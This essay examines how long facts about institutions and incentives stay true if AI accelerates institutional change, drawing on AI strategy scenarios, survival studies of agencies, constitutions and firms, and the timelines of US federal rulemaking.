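# Whether Facts About Institutions and Incentives Stay Valid When AI Speeds Up Institutional Change

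## Why AI strategy depends on facts about institutions

AI strategy is research into what governments, companies and other actors should do so that the development of advanced AI goes well, and it usually produces a plan. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) breaks planning into steps: identify the actors whose behaviour might change; work out what they could do, what it would be good for them to do and what their incentives are; then find a way to get them to act better. Working out an actor's options and incentives requires facts about legislatures, agencies, courts and firms, and a plan that gets those facts wrong can fail even if it is right about the technology.

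The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters released in July 2026, contains such a plan, called Plan A. The United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI data centres and to put off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The forecasters offer it as a recommendation and not as a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, the plan rests on premises like these:

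- China would accept, because it is behind in the race and an enforced tie would favour it.
- Governments can control the supply of AI chips, because only a few companies design or make them, and Washington or Beijing has a hold over all of those companies.
- Existing companies go on training the models, inside the monitored data centres.
- Arms-control agreements between rivals do not last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years.

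None of these is a fact about AI. The plan's timetable depends on the premise about arms control. The agreement will probably collapse sooner or later, so the two countries have to get what they need from it within a decade or two. If agreements of this kind usually lasted a century, the main reason for hurrying would be gone, and the plan would have to change.

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes behaviour. The term also covers the organisations that apply those rules, such as legislatures, agencies, courts and firms. An institutional claim is about how an institution is set up, what it can do or how it usually acts. An incentive claim is about what an actor gains or loses by acting in a certain way, and so what it will probably do. Strategists today make both kinds of claim about the time after one or more capability jumps. A capability jump is a rise in what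 AI systems can do that is large and fast compared with the years before it.

Many claims about institutions are ambiguous between formal power, which is what the rules allow an actor to do, and actual power, which is what it can bring about. A government can have a lot of formal power but little actual power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the US government as "playing catch-up" on advanced AI, with the technical expertise held by a handful of companies that had made only voluntary commitments to share information (CNAS 2025). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined the opposite case in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022). The central tool of his hypothetical international agency is "informal legitimacy", meaning that governments follow its recommendations by default because the recommendations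 are well informed and well argued, whether or not any treaty requires it.

Often nobody knows how much power a formal right gives its holder in practice until the holder tries to use it. For example, the AI developer Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with a say over the company's board. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. This is one reader's inference, and it is hard to confirm or refute without an open conflict between the trust and the company.

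### Four kinds of claim

Plan A also drew an objection that involves every kind of claim a strategist is likely to need. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objected that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

Part of the complaint concerns formal rules about who has the authority to do what. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, so even a determined president cannot carry out Plan A alone. Claims about formal rules are the easiest to check because the rules are written down, and they usually stop being true on a particular day.

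Claims about capacity and practice describe what an institution can carry out and how it usually behaves, whatever the rules permit. Friedman's main point here is that a state's capacity depends on the task. China is good at financing infrastructure and directing firms, but much less suited to independent audits or truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but far less ability to direct firms and physical infrastructure quickly. On this reading, Plan A relies on each country having the strengths of both. Claims about capacity tend to become outdated gradually, with no official notice when they stop being true.

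AI strategy also depends on claims about incentives. Friedman argued that the Chinese Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and that it might fully understand the dangers of advanced AI and still prefer a weaker system it controls to a stronger one it shares. Such claims depend on payoffs, so a jump in AI capabilities that changes the payoffs can make them false even if every statute, agency and official stays in place.

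All of this rests on general regularities, such as the tendency of rivals to care about their relative position even when they face a common danger. These regularities look like the safest thing to build on because they do not depend on any particular law or organisation, but they are vague. Knowing that rivals compete does not help a planner predict whether a given agreement will survive the next election, and planners mostly need specific predictions of that kind.

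It is important to distinguish the four because the same sentence can express more than one of them. "The government cannot stop a company from releasing a model" might mean that no law lets the government do so, that no agency has the staff to do it, or that no president would gain by trying. A new law allowing it would make the sentence false in the first sense but not in the second.

### The assumption as an argument

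Strategists who rely on such claims seldom defend the practice, but the reasoning behind it is not hard to reconstruct:

1. Institutions change slowly compared with AI.
2. So what an observer finds true of institutions today will still be true when the plan is used.
3. So the plan may rely on it.

Much ordinary experience supports the opening premise. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, assumes a version of it: the institutional capacity to govern well takes a long time to build, so governments that wait for uncertainty to clear may have too little time left to prepare. Astral Codex Ten similarly expresses doubt that even a nimble and competent government could respond well to an AI transition that took only a year or two.

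Both remarks, though, are about how long it takes to build something. They are weaker evidence about how long it takes to abolish, bypass or take over something that already exists. A regulator that took ten years to become competent could lose its budget in one vote. Slow construction matters for a plan that needs a new institution, but a plan that relies on an existing one depends on how quickly any of these could happen to it.

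Even if institutions change slowly compared with AI, it also doesn't follow that today's observations will still be true when a planner uses them. "Slowly compared with AI" is a ratio, but the planner needs to know whether a claim will stay true for the actual time between observation and use. If AI capabilities doubled every few months and institutions changed a hundred times more slowly, a plan for use in thirty years would still rely on outdated facts. The lifetime of a claim can be expressed as a half-life, the time after which half of a group of similar claims have stopped being true. The argument relies on the unstated assumption that this lifetime stays what it was before, however capable AI becomes.

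There are three main reasons to doubt that it will, and each is a challenge to the premise that institutions change slowly.

AI systems could shorten the official processes that make institutions slow by doing some of the drafting, reading and replying that staff do when they make a rule or decide a case. Some of the delay comes from waiting, bargaining and legally required notice, which faster drafting does not remove. Researchers also disagree about whether institutions lag behind AI.

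Rapid restructuring is a bigger concern with firms than with governments, because a few people can decide in private to change a company's ownership, policies or leadership. The firms whose behaviour matters most to AI strategy are also young, so planners have only a short record for judging which of their features will last.

A state takeover of an AI company would change who makes its decisions. State control covers any government power over a firm's decisions, from purchasing conditions to full ownership, which is nationalization. Stein-Perlman put the power to expropriate property and nationalize companies near the top of a list of strategically relevant things that states can do. Even so, a plan can easily omit it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A observed that none of its many scenarios had the US government simply take over the AI companies, despite strong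 political motives for doing so. A takeover would be especially awkward for a planner because it would falsify many claims at once, and the plan's assumptions about shareholders, boards, competition and voluntary commitments would all need rechecking.

### Nearcasting

Most plans assume, without saying so, that the key events in AI will happen in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky stated this assumption in 2022 and built a method on it, called AI strategy nearcasting. Stein-Perlman quotes his definition of nearcasting as the attempt to answer key strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that the key events happen "in a world that is otherwise relatively similar to today's". Transformative AI here means AI that could dramatically speed up scientific and technological progress. The name "nearcasting" is a play on nowcasting, in which an analyst estimates who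 would win an election if it were held today, which is easier than predicting the actual result.

Karnofsky applied the method to an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They can also hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying something similar and less safe. AI has many new commercial uses, but it does not yet fully automate research, and the world economy is not growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times its present rate. Little else has changed. In the *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, he also left the world's political arrangements mostly as they are, with the same governments over the same populations, partly to avoid distractions and partly to describe an outcome many parties could accept.

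Karnofsky gave three reasons for working this way. First, a nearcast is a starting point. After deciding what would be best in a world like the present one, a strategist can ask how the real future is likely to differ and which conclusions would then change. Second, the assumption of a world like the present one is most likely to hold if transformative AI comes soon, which is also when people would have the least time to react and preparation would be most valuable. Third, a strategist who repeats the exercise every few years can see how the answers change and perhaps learn from that. Karnofsky declined to call this a good feedback loop, but he valued it because AI strategy has so few others.

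The point about early arrival matters most of the three for whether claims about institutions stay valid, but it assumes that institutions change a little each year, so that less time means less change. If AI capability itself drives institutional change, early arrival gives much less reason to expect those claims to hold. Two years with an enormous jump in capability could change governments and firms more than twenty years with little progress. Whether time or AI capability changes institutions more is an empirical question, and a planner who adopts the nearcasting assumption has implicitly taken a position on it.

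Karnofsky granted that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, though he did not find the case for this especially strong. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and thought its conclusions would deserve far less trust than those of good natural science. He still thought people were doing too little of this work.

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that the world has barely changed by the time people can tell that transformative AI is close, so nearly all of the change must come afterwards and very fast. He called this a key way in which reality was likely to differ from the scenario, which he kept mainly because a single crucial period is easier to picture. He later wrote that by the time the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) has fallen, the world may already be very unfamiliar and governments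 may have taken drastic action, though a number of powerful governments may still mostly respect one another's borders. So even in Karnofsky's own method, the assumption of a barely changed world covers the approach to transformative AI and gives little assurance about the period after it.

In a footnote, Karnofsky wrote that he generally trusted predictions about what technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will use widely or how they will live. His example was self-driving cars, where forecasts raise questions about regulation and the economy. This seems to conflict with a method that assumes regulation and the economy won't change. The two are consistent if "no change" is the least arbitrary guess for someone who cannot predict the change, but then planners should treat it as a placeholder rather than as something they know.

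### Five claims from the end of 2024

The assumption is easier to judge against definite statements than in general. At the end of 2024 a strategist could have written down each of the following as a fact about the world, and few colleagues would have objected:

1. A major US federal regulation takes years.
2. Congress rarely passes AI statutes.
3. A leading developer will keep its published pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate.
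4. Private firms decide which frontier models to release in the United States, frontier models being the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.
5. Rivalry stops any one developer from slowing down alone.

Claims 1 and 2 are about what institutions have the capacity to do and what they do in practice. The US Constitution allows Congress to pass an AI statute every month, but the claim is that Congress does not. Claim 4 covers both formal and actual power. It would be false if a law gave officials a veto over releases, or if companies routinely asked for permission that no law required. Claim 5 is a general pattern that strategists apply to one industry.

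Claim 3 combines a firm's written rule with an assumption about its incentives, and a good deal of planning in 2024 depended on it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (September 2024) is a primer on promises that, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place. Its main example is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could not prevent users from eliciting such advice, or could not protect the model from theft, should not deploy or even store it. Regulators might one day enforce such commitments, but most discussion at the time was about voluntary ones. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind,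 and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce similar ones.

The three published pledges varied in firmness. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model it still rated "high" risk after protections, and from further developing one it still rated "critical". Google DeepMind pledged either to pause deployment or development or to adopt additional protocols, which left it a way to continue. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with its safety procedures. The version in force at the end of the year, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), retained a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Its summary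 added that if Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

A developer can fail to keep a pledge like these by not pausing when the condition for a pause is met, or by rewriting the pledge beforehand. Rewriting it is more honest, since everyone can read the new text, but either way the pause that a plan relied on doesn't happen.

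Claims 3 and 5 are also in tension. If rivalry prevents any developer from slowing down alone, a pledge to pause is weakest when pausing would lose the developer its lead. But a commenter on the *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* thought that part of the pressure to race was closer to psychology than to deep strategy, and that fairly small incentives might overcome it. Karnofsky's scenario departs from claim 5 by giving Magma a lead of 6 to 24 months. Without such a lead, a strategist could rely on both claims only if rivals would pause at the same time or the condition for pausing never arose.

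## How long facts about institutions last without AI

Researchers have measured how long government agencies, constitutions and companies survived in periods when AI played almost no part. Their data imply half-lives from about ten years to more than two hundred. Some of that spread reflects real differences in survival, and some arises because researchers disagree about which institutions to include and what counts as an ending.

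### Williamson's four levels

The economist Oliver Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, sorted institutions into four levels by how fast they change. The kinds of claim that AI strategists make fit these levels fairly well.

| Level | What it contains | Time for a major change | Claims that belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | Norms, traditions, religion | 100 to 1,000 years | General regularities |
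| Formal rules | Constitutions, laws, property rights | 10 to 100 years | Who has the authority to do what |
| Governance arrangements | Contracts, and how organisations divide up their work | 1 to 10 years | Capacity and practice |
| Prices and quantities | Wages, output, what firms sell | Continuous | Incentives |

These time scales are one economist's order-of-magnitude estimates, and they refer to major changes. Congress can amend a statute in an afternoon, but a change like building the European Union takes decades. In 2000, Williamson described the European Union as fifty years old and still in its early stages.

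Whether a rule is written down is a poor guide to its level. A developer's pledge to pause is a formal text, but it belongs with governance arrangements because the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Williamson expected people to re-examine such arrangements every one to ten years, so a plan that needed the pledges of 2024 to last longer was already optimistic. Claims about incentives span more than one level. A company's gain from releasing a model early depends on prices and rival products, which change constantly, and on liability law, which changes much less.

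Each of Williamson's levels limits the one below it. Firms draw up contracts within the law, and legislators write laws within the customs of their society. Influence also runs upwards, but Williamson mostly left that out. This is a serious gap for thinking about AI, because cheap machine labour would first change prices, at the bottom level, and those changes would then affect the agencies and laws above. He acknowledged that economists still needed a way to treat technical and organisational innovation together.

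He also allowed a large exception to his time scales. Civil wars, occupations, coups and financial crises occasionally let people rewrite the formal rules quickly. He thought such opportunities were rare and that societies often used them poorly.

### How long agencies, constitutions and companies survive

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, and its results largely supported the common belief that government agencies, once created, last forever. Only 27 agencies, about 15% of those that existed in 1923, had ended by 1973. At that rate, half of a group of agencies would last more than 200 years.

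*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 426 agencies it lists that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the research. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so roughly 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year, which corresponds to a half-life of about 18 years.

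Much of the disagreement comes from how Kaufman and Lewis chose their agencies. Lewis criticised Kaufman for comparing only two dates, 1923 and 1973, which missed the short-lived agencies that began and ended between them. He also criticised Kaufman for looking only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent commissions.

Lewis's definition, by contrast, makes the estimate shorter. He counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, but also if its name, location and functions had changed, even when the staff and some of the work carried on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Eighteen years is therefore a reasonable estimate for claims about a particular organisation, such as who runs it or which department it answers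 to, but too short for broader claims, such as that the federal government regulates railways.

But other research is consistent with his result. Glor (2013) searched the academic literature for studies of organisational mortality, expecting to find the highest death rates in the private sector, but the highest average rates were in the US federal government.

An agency's risk of being ended depends a good deal on politics. In Lewis's statistical model, an agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk more than tripled if one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. War multiplied the risk by about two and a half, because presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilise. An agency that Congress had created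 by statute was about half as likely to end as one that rested on executive action. A strategist can check most of these conditions in advance instead of assuming that every agency faces the average risk.

Even constitutions, which are partly meant to bind later governments, often don't last long. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions of independent states since 1789, excluding the United Kingdom. Their average lifespan was 17 years. Half are gone by age 18, and only 19% reach 50. The same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. The US Constitution, which shapes most American intuitions on the subject, is an extreme outlier.

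The average constitution lasted 32 years in Western Europe and 12 in Latin America. The average also fell over time, from 21 years in the period up to the First World War to 12 years since, and a trend towards shorter lives remained after Elkins and colleagues had allowed for wars, coups and other causes. So the speed of institutional change shifted a good deal over two centuries without AI.

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) used records of more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009. It counted a firm as born when it first reported sales and dead when it stopped reporting them. The half-life was between 7 and 12 years depending on the statistical method, and typically about 10. The lowest estimate counts only firms that both appeared and disappeared within the period, so it leaves out long-lived firms, the opposite mistake to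 Kaufman's. An old firm was roughly as likely to disappear in the next year as a young one.

Of the companies that disappeared, 45% merged or were acquired, and only 8% went bankrupt or were liquidated. After a merger, the staff and products may stay much the same, but claims about who makes the decisions probably stop being true. The data also cover companies only once they are on the stock market, so they give little information about young private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024.

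### Claims that fail while the organisation survives

All of these studies record whether an organisation or a document still exists, not whether claims about it are still true. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credited the Norwegian constitution's 200 years of life to how easy it is to change. Elkins and colleagues similarly estimated that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, against 13% for one that is hard to amend. A survival study counts Norway's constitution as one institution that lasted two centuries, but a claim about a particular clause of the 1814 text could have become false much sooner.

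A single constitutional amendment usually changes little. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, the versions before and after a year with amendments had a correlation of 0.98, while replacement constitutions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their predecessors. But small changes accumulate, and some of the most important ones don't alter the text.

Political scientists have names for the ways in which an institution can change while it appears to stand still. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen developed the scheme in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). Three of them matter most here:

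- **Layering** means adding new rules on top of old ones, or beside them. A legislature that lacks the votes to cut a state pension can introduce tax relief for private saving instead, and after thirty years the private scheme may be the one that most better-off workers rely on.
- **Drift** happens when the rules stay the same but the world around them changes, so their effect changes too. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year that prices rise.
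- **Conversion** means using existing rules for a new purpose. American judges review whether laws are constitutional, although the Constitution does not explicitly give them that power.

Mahoney and Thelen argued that the likely type of institutional change depends on how easily opponents can block a formal change and how much discretion officials have in applying the existing rules. Where opponents can block change easily, as in the United States, reformers tend to resort to layering, or the rules drift. A count of surviving organisations can't detect either kind of change.

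Drift is the kind of institutional change an AI strategist is most likely to miss, because it can happen without anyone making a decision. Suppose a law applies to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation, the law will cover fewer of the models it was written for. The claim "the law covers the most dangerous models" would then be false, even though the statute and the agency still existed.

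Claims about institutions can also stay true after those institutions are replaced. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844, more than any other country, and Elkins and colleagues describe its regime as authoritarian throughout. A prediction in 1850 that a strongman would be in charge fifty years later would have been more accurate than one based on the constitution's text. In Chile, by contrast, the 1980 constitution that General Pinochet commissioned survived the return of democracy, with large amendments.

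Claims about an organisation can therefore have a longer or shorter half-life than the organisation itself. The organisation's half-life is still a useful starting point, because counts of organisations exist while comparable counts of claims are hard to find.

### Long calm and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that US policy on subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides stayed nearly the same for years and then changed sharply within a short time. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. They later found a similar pattern in government budgets, where most yearly changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and fewer were medium-sized than a bell curve would predict.

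In their explanation, legislators can pay attention to only a few issues at once, so they leave most policy to specialists who are broadly content with it. When an issue reaches the top of the agenda, new people get involved and large changes become possible. Rules that require many people to agree strengthen this pattern, because they hold back small adjustments while pressure for change builds.

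The obstacles that slow an institution's change in ordinary years may also make its eventual changes larger. This undermines the premise that institutions change slowly, and it makes a long period of little change weak evidence that the next few years will be similar.

The 2008 financial crisis shows how quickly conversion, the use of an existing rule for a new purpose, can happen while the rule's text stays the same. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Within a week the US Treasury had asked Congress for authority to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets, chiefly those tied to mortgages. The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September, then passed a revised version on 3 October, and the president signed it the same day. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would spend up to $250 billion of the money on shares in banks.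 The statute defined troubled assets broadly enough to allow this, so the main use of the law changed within eleven days without an amendment.

Much else stayed the same. The Treasury still needed the consent of Congress, as the first House vote showed. The Dodd-Frank Act, the general overhaul of financial regulation, did not become law until July 2010, and agencies then spent years writing the detailed rules.

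The pandemic response followed a similar course. The president declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and two weeks later signed a relief act worth roughly $2 trillion. In May the House allowed members to vote by proxy for the first time. This made the statement "representatives must be present to vote" false until January 2023, when a new majority ended proxy voting and the statement became true again. The Food and Drug Administration authorised a first vaccine in December 2020, far faster than normal, but it used emergency powers that Congress had created years before and still waited for results from a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers. The November election took place on its usual date.

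In both cases, claims about how fast the government acts and how much it will spend became false within weeks, while claims about whose consent it needs stayed true. Two emergencies in one stable democracy can't establish a general rule, and governments have gone further in wartime, even seizing companies. Still, the pattern is consistent with the constitutional data. Elkins and colleagues found that wars and crises make constitutions more likely to be replaced, but more than half survive even major shocks.

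### From half-life to failure rate

To apply these lifetimes to a plan, it helps to convert them into a failure rate, which is the chance per year that a claim which is still true stops being true. If the rate is constant, it equals 0.693 divided by the half-life in years, and the chance that a claim lasts *t* years is

e^(−rate × *t*), or equivalently 0.5^(*t* ÷ half-life).

A claim with a ten-year half-life has a failure rate of about 7% a year and an 87% chance of lasting two years. If institutional change ran ten times faster, the half-life would be one year and the chance of lasting two years would fall to 25%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the baseline:

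| Group | Half-life | Chance of lasting two years | The same, if change runs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies (Daepp and colleagues) | 10 years | 87% | 25% |
| US agencies begun since 1946 (Lewis) | 18 years | 93% | 46% |
| Constitutions (Elkins and colleagues) | 19 years | 93% | 48% |
| US agencies of 1923 (Kaufman) | over 200 years | 99% | 94% |

Without a speed-up, the four groups look much alike over two years, and a planner could ignore the differences. With a tenfold speed-up, a claim may be very likely to stay valid or have only about an even chance, depending on whether the planner uses Kaufman's estimate or Lewis's.

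Plans also rely on several claims at once. If five claims each have a ten-year half-life and fail independently, the chance that all five are still true after two years is 50%. If they go out of date ten times as fast, the chance is about one in a thousand.

A constant rate fits listed companies reasonably well, although Daepp and colleagues found signs that more firms reach a very old age than it would predict. It fits constitutions less well. According to a passage from the book, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), the risk of replacement peaks at about age fifteen and then declines over a long period.

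Bursts of institutional change are a bigger problem than a claim's age. Suppose 2% of the remaining claims fail in each quiet year and 40% fail in a crisis year, with one crisis each decade. About half survive the ten years, so the half-life is still ten years. But 96% survive two quiet years, and only 59% survive two years that include the crisis. A constant failure rate with the same half-life would give 87% survival over any two years, which is roughly right on average but too low for quiet periods and too high for periods that include a crisis.

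Claims also fail together in a crisis, so the calculation for five independent claims no longer applies. A plan will tend to keep nearly all of its assumptions or lose several at once. A strategist preparing for a capability jump will probably need the plan in a crisis year, when the average rate is most misleading.

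## What happens to official procedures when AI does part of the work

The first of the five claims from the end of 2024 is that a major US federal regulation takes years to make. "Major" is a legal term that roughly means the rule affects the US economy by at least $100 million a year. Because the claim is about speed, it could become false without a crisis if AI systems did enough of the work that now takes years.

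### Where the years go

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced sixteen rules from the start of work to final publication. They took just over four years on average. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission took just over one year, those from the Department of Transportation just over three, those from the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and those from the Food and Drug Administration seven. The quickest rule took eight months and the slowest about thirteen years. Several of the non-major rules took as long as the major ones.

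Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a lower figure from an advocacy group's study: about two and a half years for rules with large economic effects, and almost four at the EPA. That study measured from when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, which probably misses some of the early work, but either figure supports the claim.

A rule passes through seven steps, and each can take time because someone has to analyze or write something, because the law requires a wait, or because someone has to agree.

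| Step | Analysis and writing | Fixed wait | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gathering data, comparing options | None | Managers approve the project |
| Drafting | The rule, its justification, estimates of cost and benefit | None | Agency lawyers, economists and leaders sign off |
| White House review | Officials read the draft and ask for changes | None (90 days is a limit, not a minimum) | The White House clears the draft |
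| Public comment | Companies and citizens write to the agency | Usually 30 to 60 days | None |
| Revision | Answering comments, redrafting | None | The agency and the White House approve again |
| Taking effect | Very little | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Congress can pass a resolution to reject the rule |
| Litigation | Briefs and evidence | Court deadlines | Judges uphold the rule or set it aside |

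The fixed waits are short. Sixty days for comment and sixty days before a major rule takes effect add up to about four months. A study for ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, found that White House reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, gives a typical figure of about two and a half months. Most major rules go through the review twice, so the waits and reviews together take seven to nine months out of a total of about four years.

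Nobody knows exactly what takes up the rest of the time. GAO listed complicated subject matter, layers of internal review, and managers who set one rule aside when Congress demands another. But none of the four agencies routinely recorded how much staff time a rule took, so they could not say how much of the delay came from work on the rule and how much from waiting for someone's attention. AI could plausibly shorten the work, but it would do much less to speed up a draft that is waiting because its subject has become politically awkward.

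When GAO's timelines are added together, about 62% of the time passes before the agency publishes a proposal and 38% between the proposal and the final rule. Outsiders mostly don't see the longer, earlier stage.

The approvals can change the rules. White House officials reviewed twelve of the sixteen rules GAO studied and obtained changes to ten, and in five cases they changed the text of the regulation itself. The SEC's rules were exempt from this review in 2009, but an executive order of February 2025 extended it to independent agencies such as the SEC. A president can therefore add an approval step as well as remove one.

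### How much faster the whole process can get

If AI accelerates a share *p* of the total time by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

When AI speeds up only part of a procedure, the other parts limit how much time it can save. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a rule takes 48 months, and AI makes the steps that fill half of that time ten times faster. Those steps then take 2.4 months instead of 24, but the rest still take 24, for a total of 26.4 months. A better AI system would hardly help further, because even if it did its half instantly, the rule would still take 24 months.

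| Share of the time accelerated tenfold | New duration | Duration if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.4 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 13.4 months | 9.6 months |
| 90% | 9.1 months | 4.8 months |

If "takes years" means at least two years, the claim becomes false once AI gives a tenfold speedup to steps that take up more than about 56% of the time. So whether it stays true depends mainly on *p*, the share of the time those steps take up, and only slightly on how capable the AI is. The agencies in GAO's study had no data on *p*.

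The same arithmetic applies to a target set by the Department of Transportation. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a first draft. A presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. That figure can't be used as *p*, which is a share of calendar time, because it measures only a share of the writing.

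The four department rules in GAO's sample took an average of 18 months to reach a published proposal and another 21 or 22 to become final. If the department always met its target, a proposal would take one month plus about two months of White House review. With the later stage unchanged, the total would fall from about 40 months to about 24. That would be a large improvement, but it would still be roughly accurate to say that rules take years.

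The revision stage might change too. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes an agency's replies to comments as largely an effort to protect a nearly finished rule from lawsuits. Agencies often hire contractors to read and summarise the comments, and an AI model could presumably do that much faster. If so, much of the revision stage is also writing, and *p* is higher than it looks.

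On the other hand, more drafts could slow down the people who check them. When the department's general counsel described the plan as "flooding the zone", the department had already lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 attorneys. It is unclear how much the extra drafts would delay the White House review. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, reviews were quicker in the early 1990s than they are now, even though the White House handled considerably more rules then, so the delay can't depend only on the number of rules.

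Court challenges could also reduce the time AI saves. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that judges can set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency's reasoning contains factual or logical errors. Language models are known to make such errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose courts threw out one in three AI-assisted rules and none of the slower ones, and the agency started again each time. The expected time to produce a rule that stands would then be about 40 months instead of 26.4, even without counting time spent on lawsuits. That would erase more than half of the time saved by using AI.

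AI can do less to speed up the passage of statutes. Congress imposes few fixed waits on itself. The House normally gives members 72 hours to read a bill but can waive this, and the Senate can skip most of its delays if no senator objects. A bill spends nearly all its time in Congress waiting while supporters look for enough votes, or sitting untouched because nobody has found them. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only afterwards. He didn't have to draft the ordinance himself, but he still needed the council's votes to pass it.

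AI can speed up some parts of a court case more than others. A US federal civil case that goes to trial typically takes around three years to get there. AI can help lawyers read documents and write briefs, but the defendant still normally has 21 days to answer the complaint, each side usually has 30 days to respond to a request for documents, and a judge and often a jury have to reach a decision.

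### Waiting periods are rules too

The part of a procedure that AI doesn't touch can still get shorter, although it is fixed in the formula. Legislators and officials created the waiting periods, and the law that imposes them also sets out when an agency may skip them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can issue a rule without first proposing it if it finds for "good cause" that asking for comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and publishes its reasons. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invite comments afterwards.

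GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them, about one in nine, as interim or direct final rules with no earlier proposal. Of the 116 interim final rules, 82 cited good cause, and 53 cited some other statute that let the agency skip the usual procedure. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year in these ways. During the pandemic, they issued 55 in response to COVID-19 alone. Thirty of the rules came from the Small Business Administration, which Congress had exempted from the notice requirements so that it could set up emergency loans quickly.

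A rule can take months even when an agency skips a step. In GAO's older sample, the proposed and final versions of one rule, on substances that damage the ozone layer, were published on the same day. The rule still took eleven months, all of them before publication.

AI and an exception together threaten the claim. In the earlier example of the 48-month rule, 62% of the time came before the proposal. If the agency skips the proposal but works at its old speed, the rule takes about 30 months. If the agency keeps every step and AI does the work that filled half of the 48 months ten times faster, the rule takes 26.4 months. Only both changes together bring it under two years, to about 16 months.

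Some officials have already tried to combine AI with faster rulemaking procedures. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the effort, a planned government AI tool called SweetREX would pick out regulations to repeal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule. It could also draft a direct final rule, which takes effect without further work unless someone objects. The group said human approval would be at the agency's discretion. The tool was still in development in August 2025.

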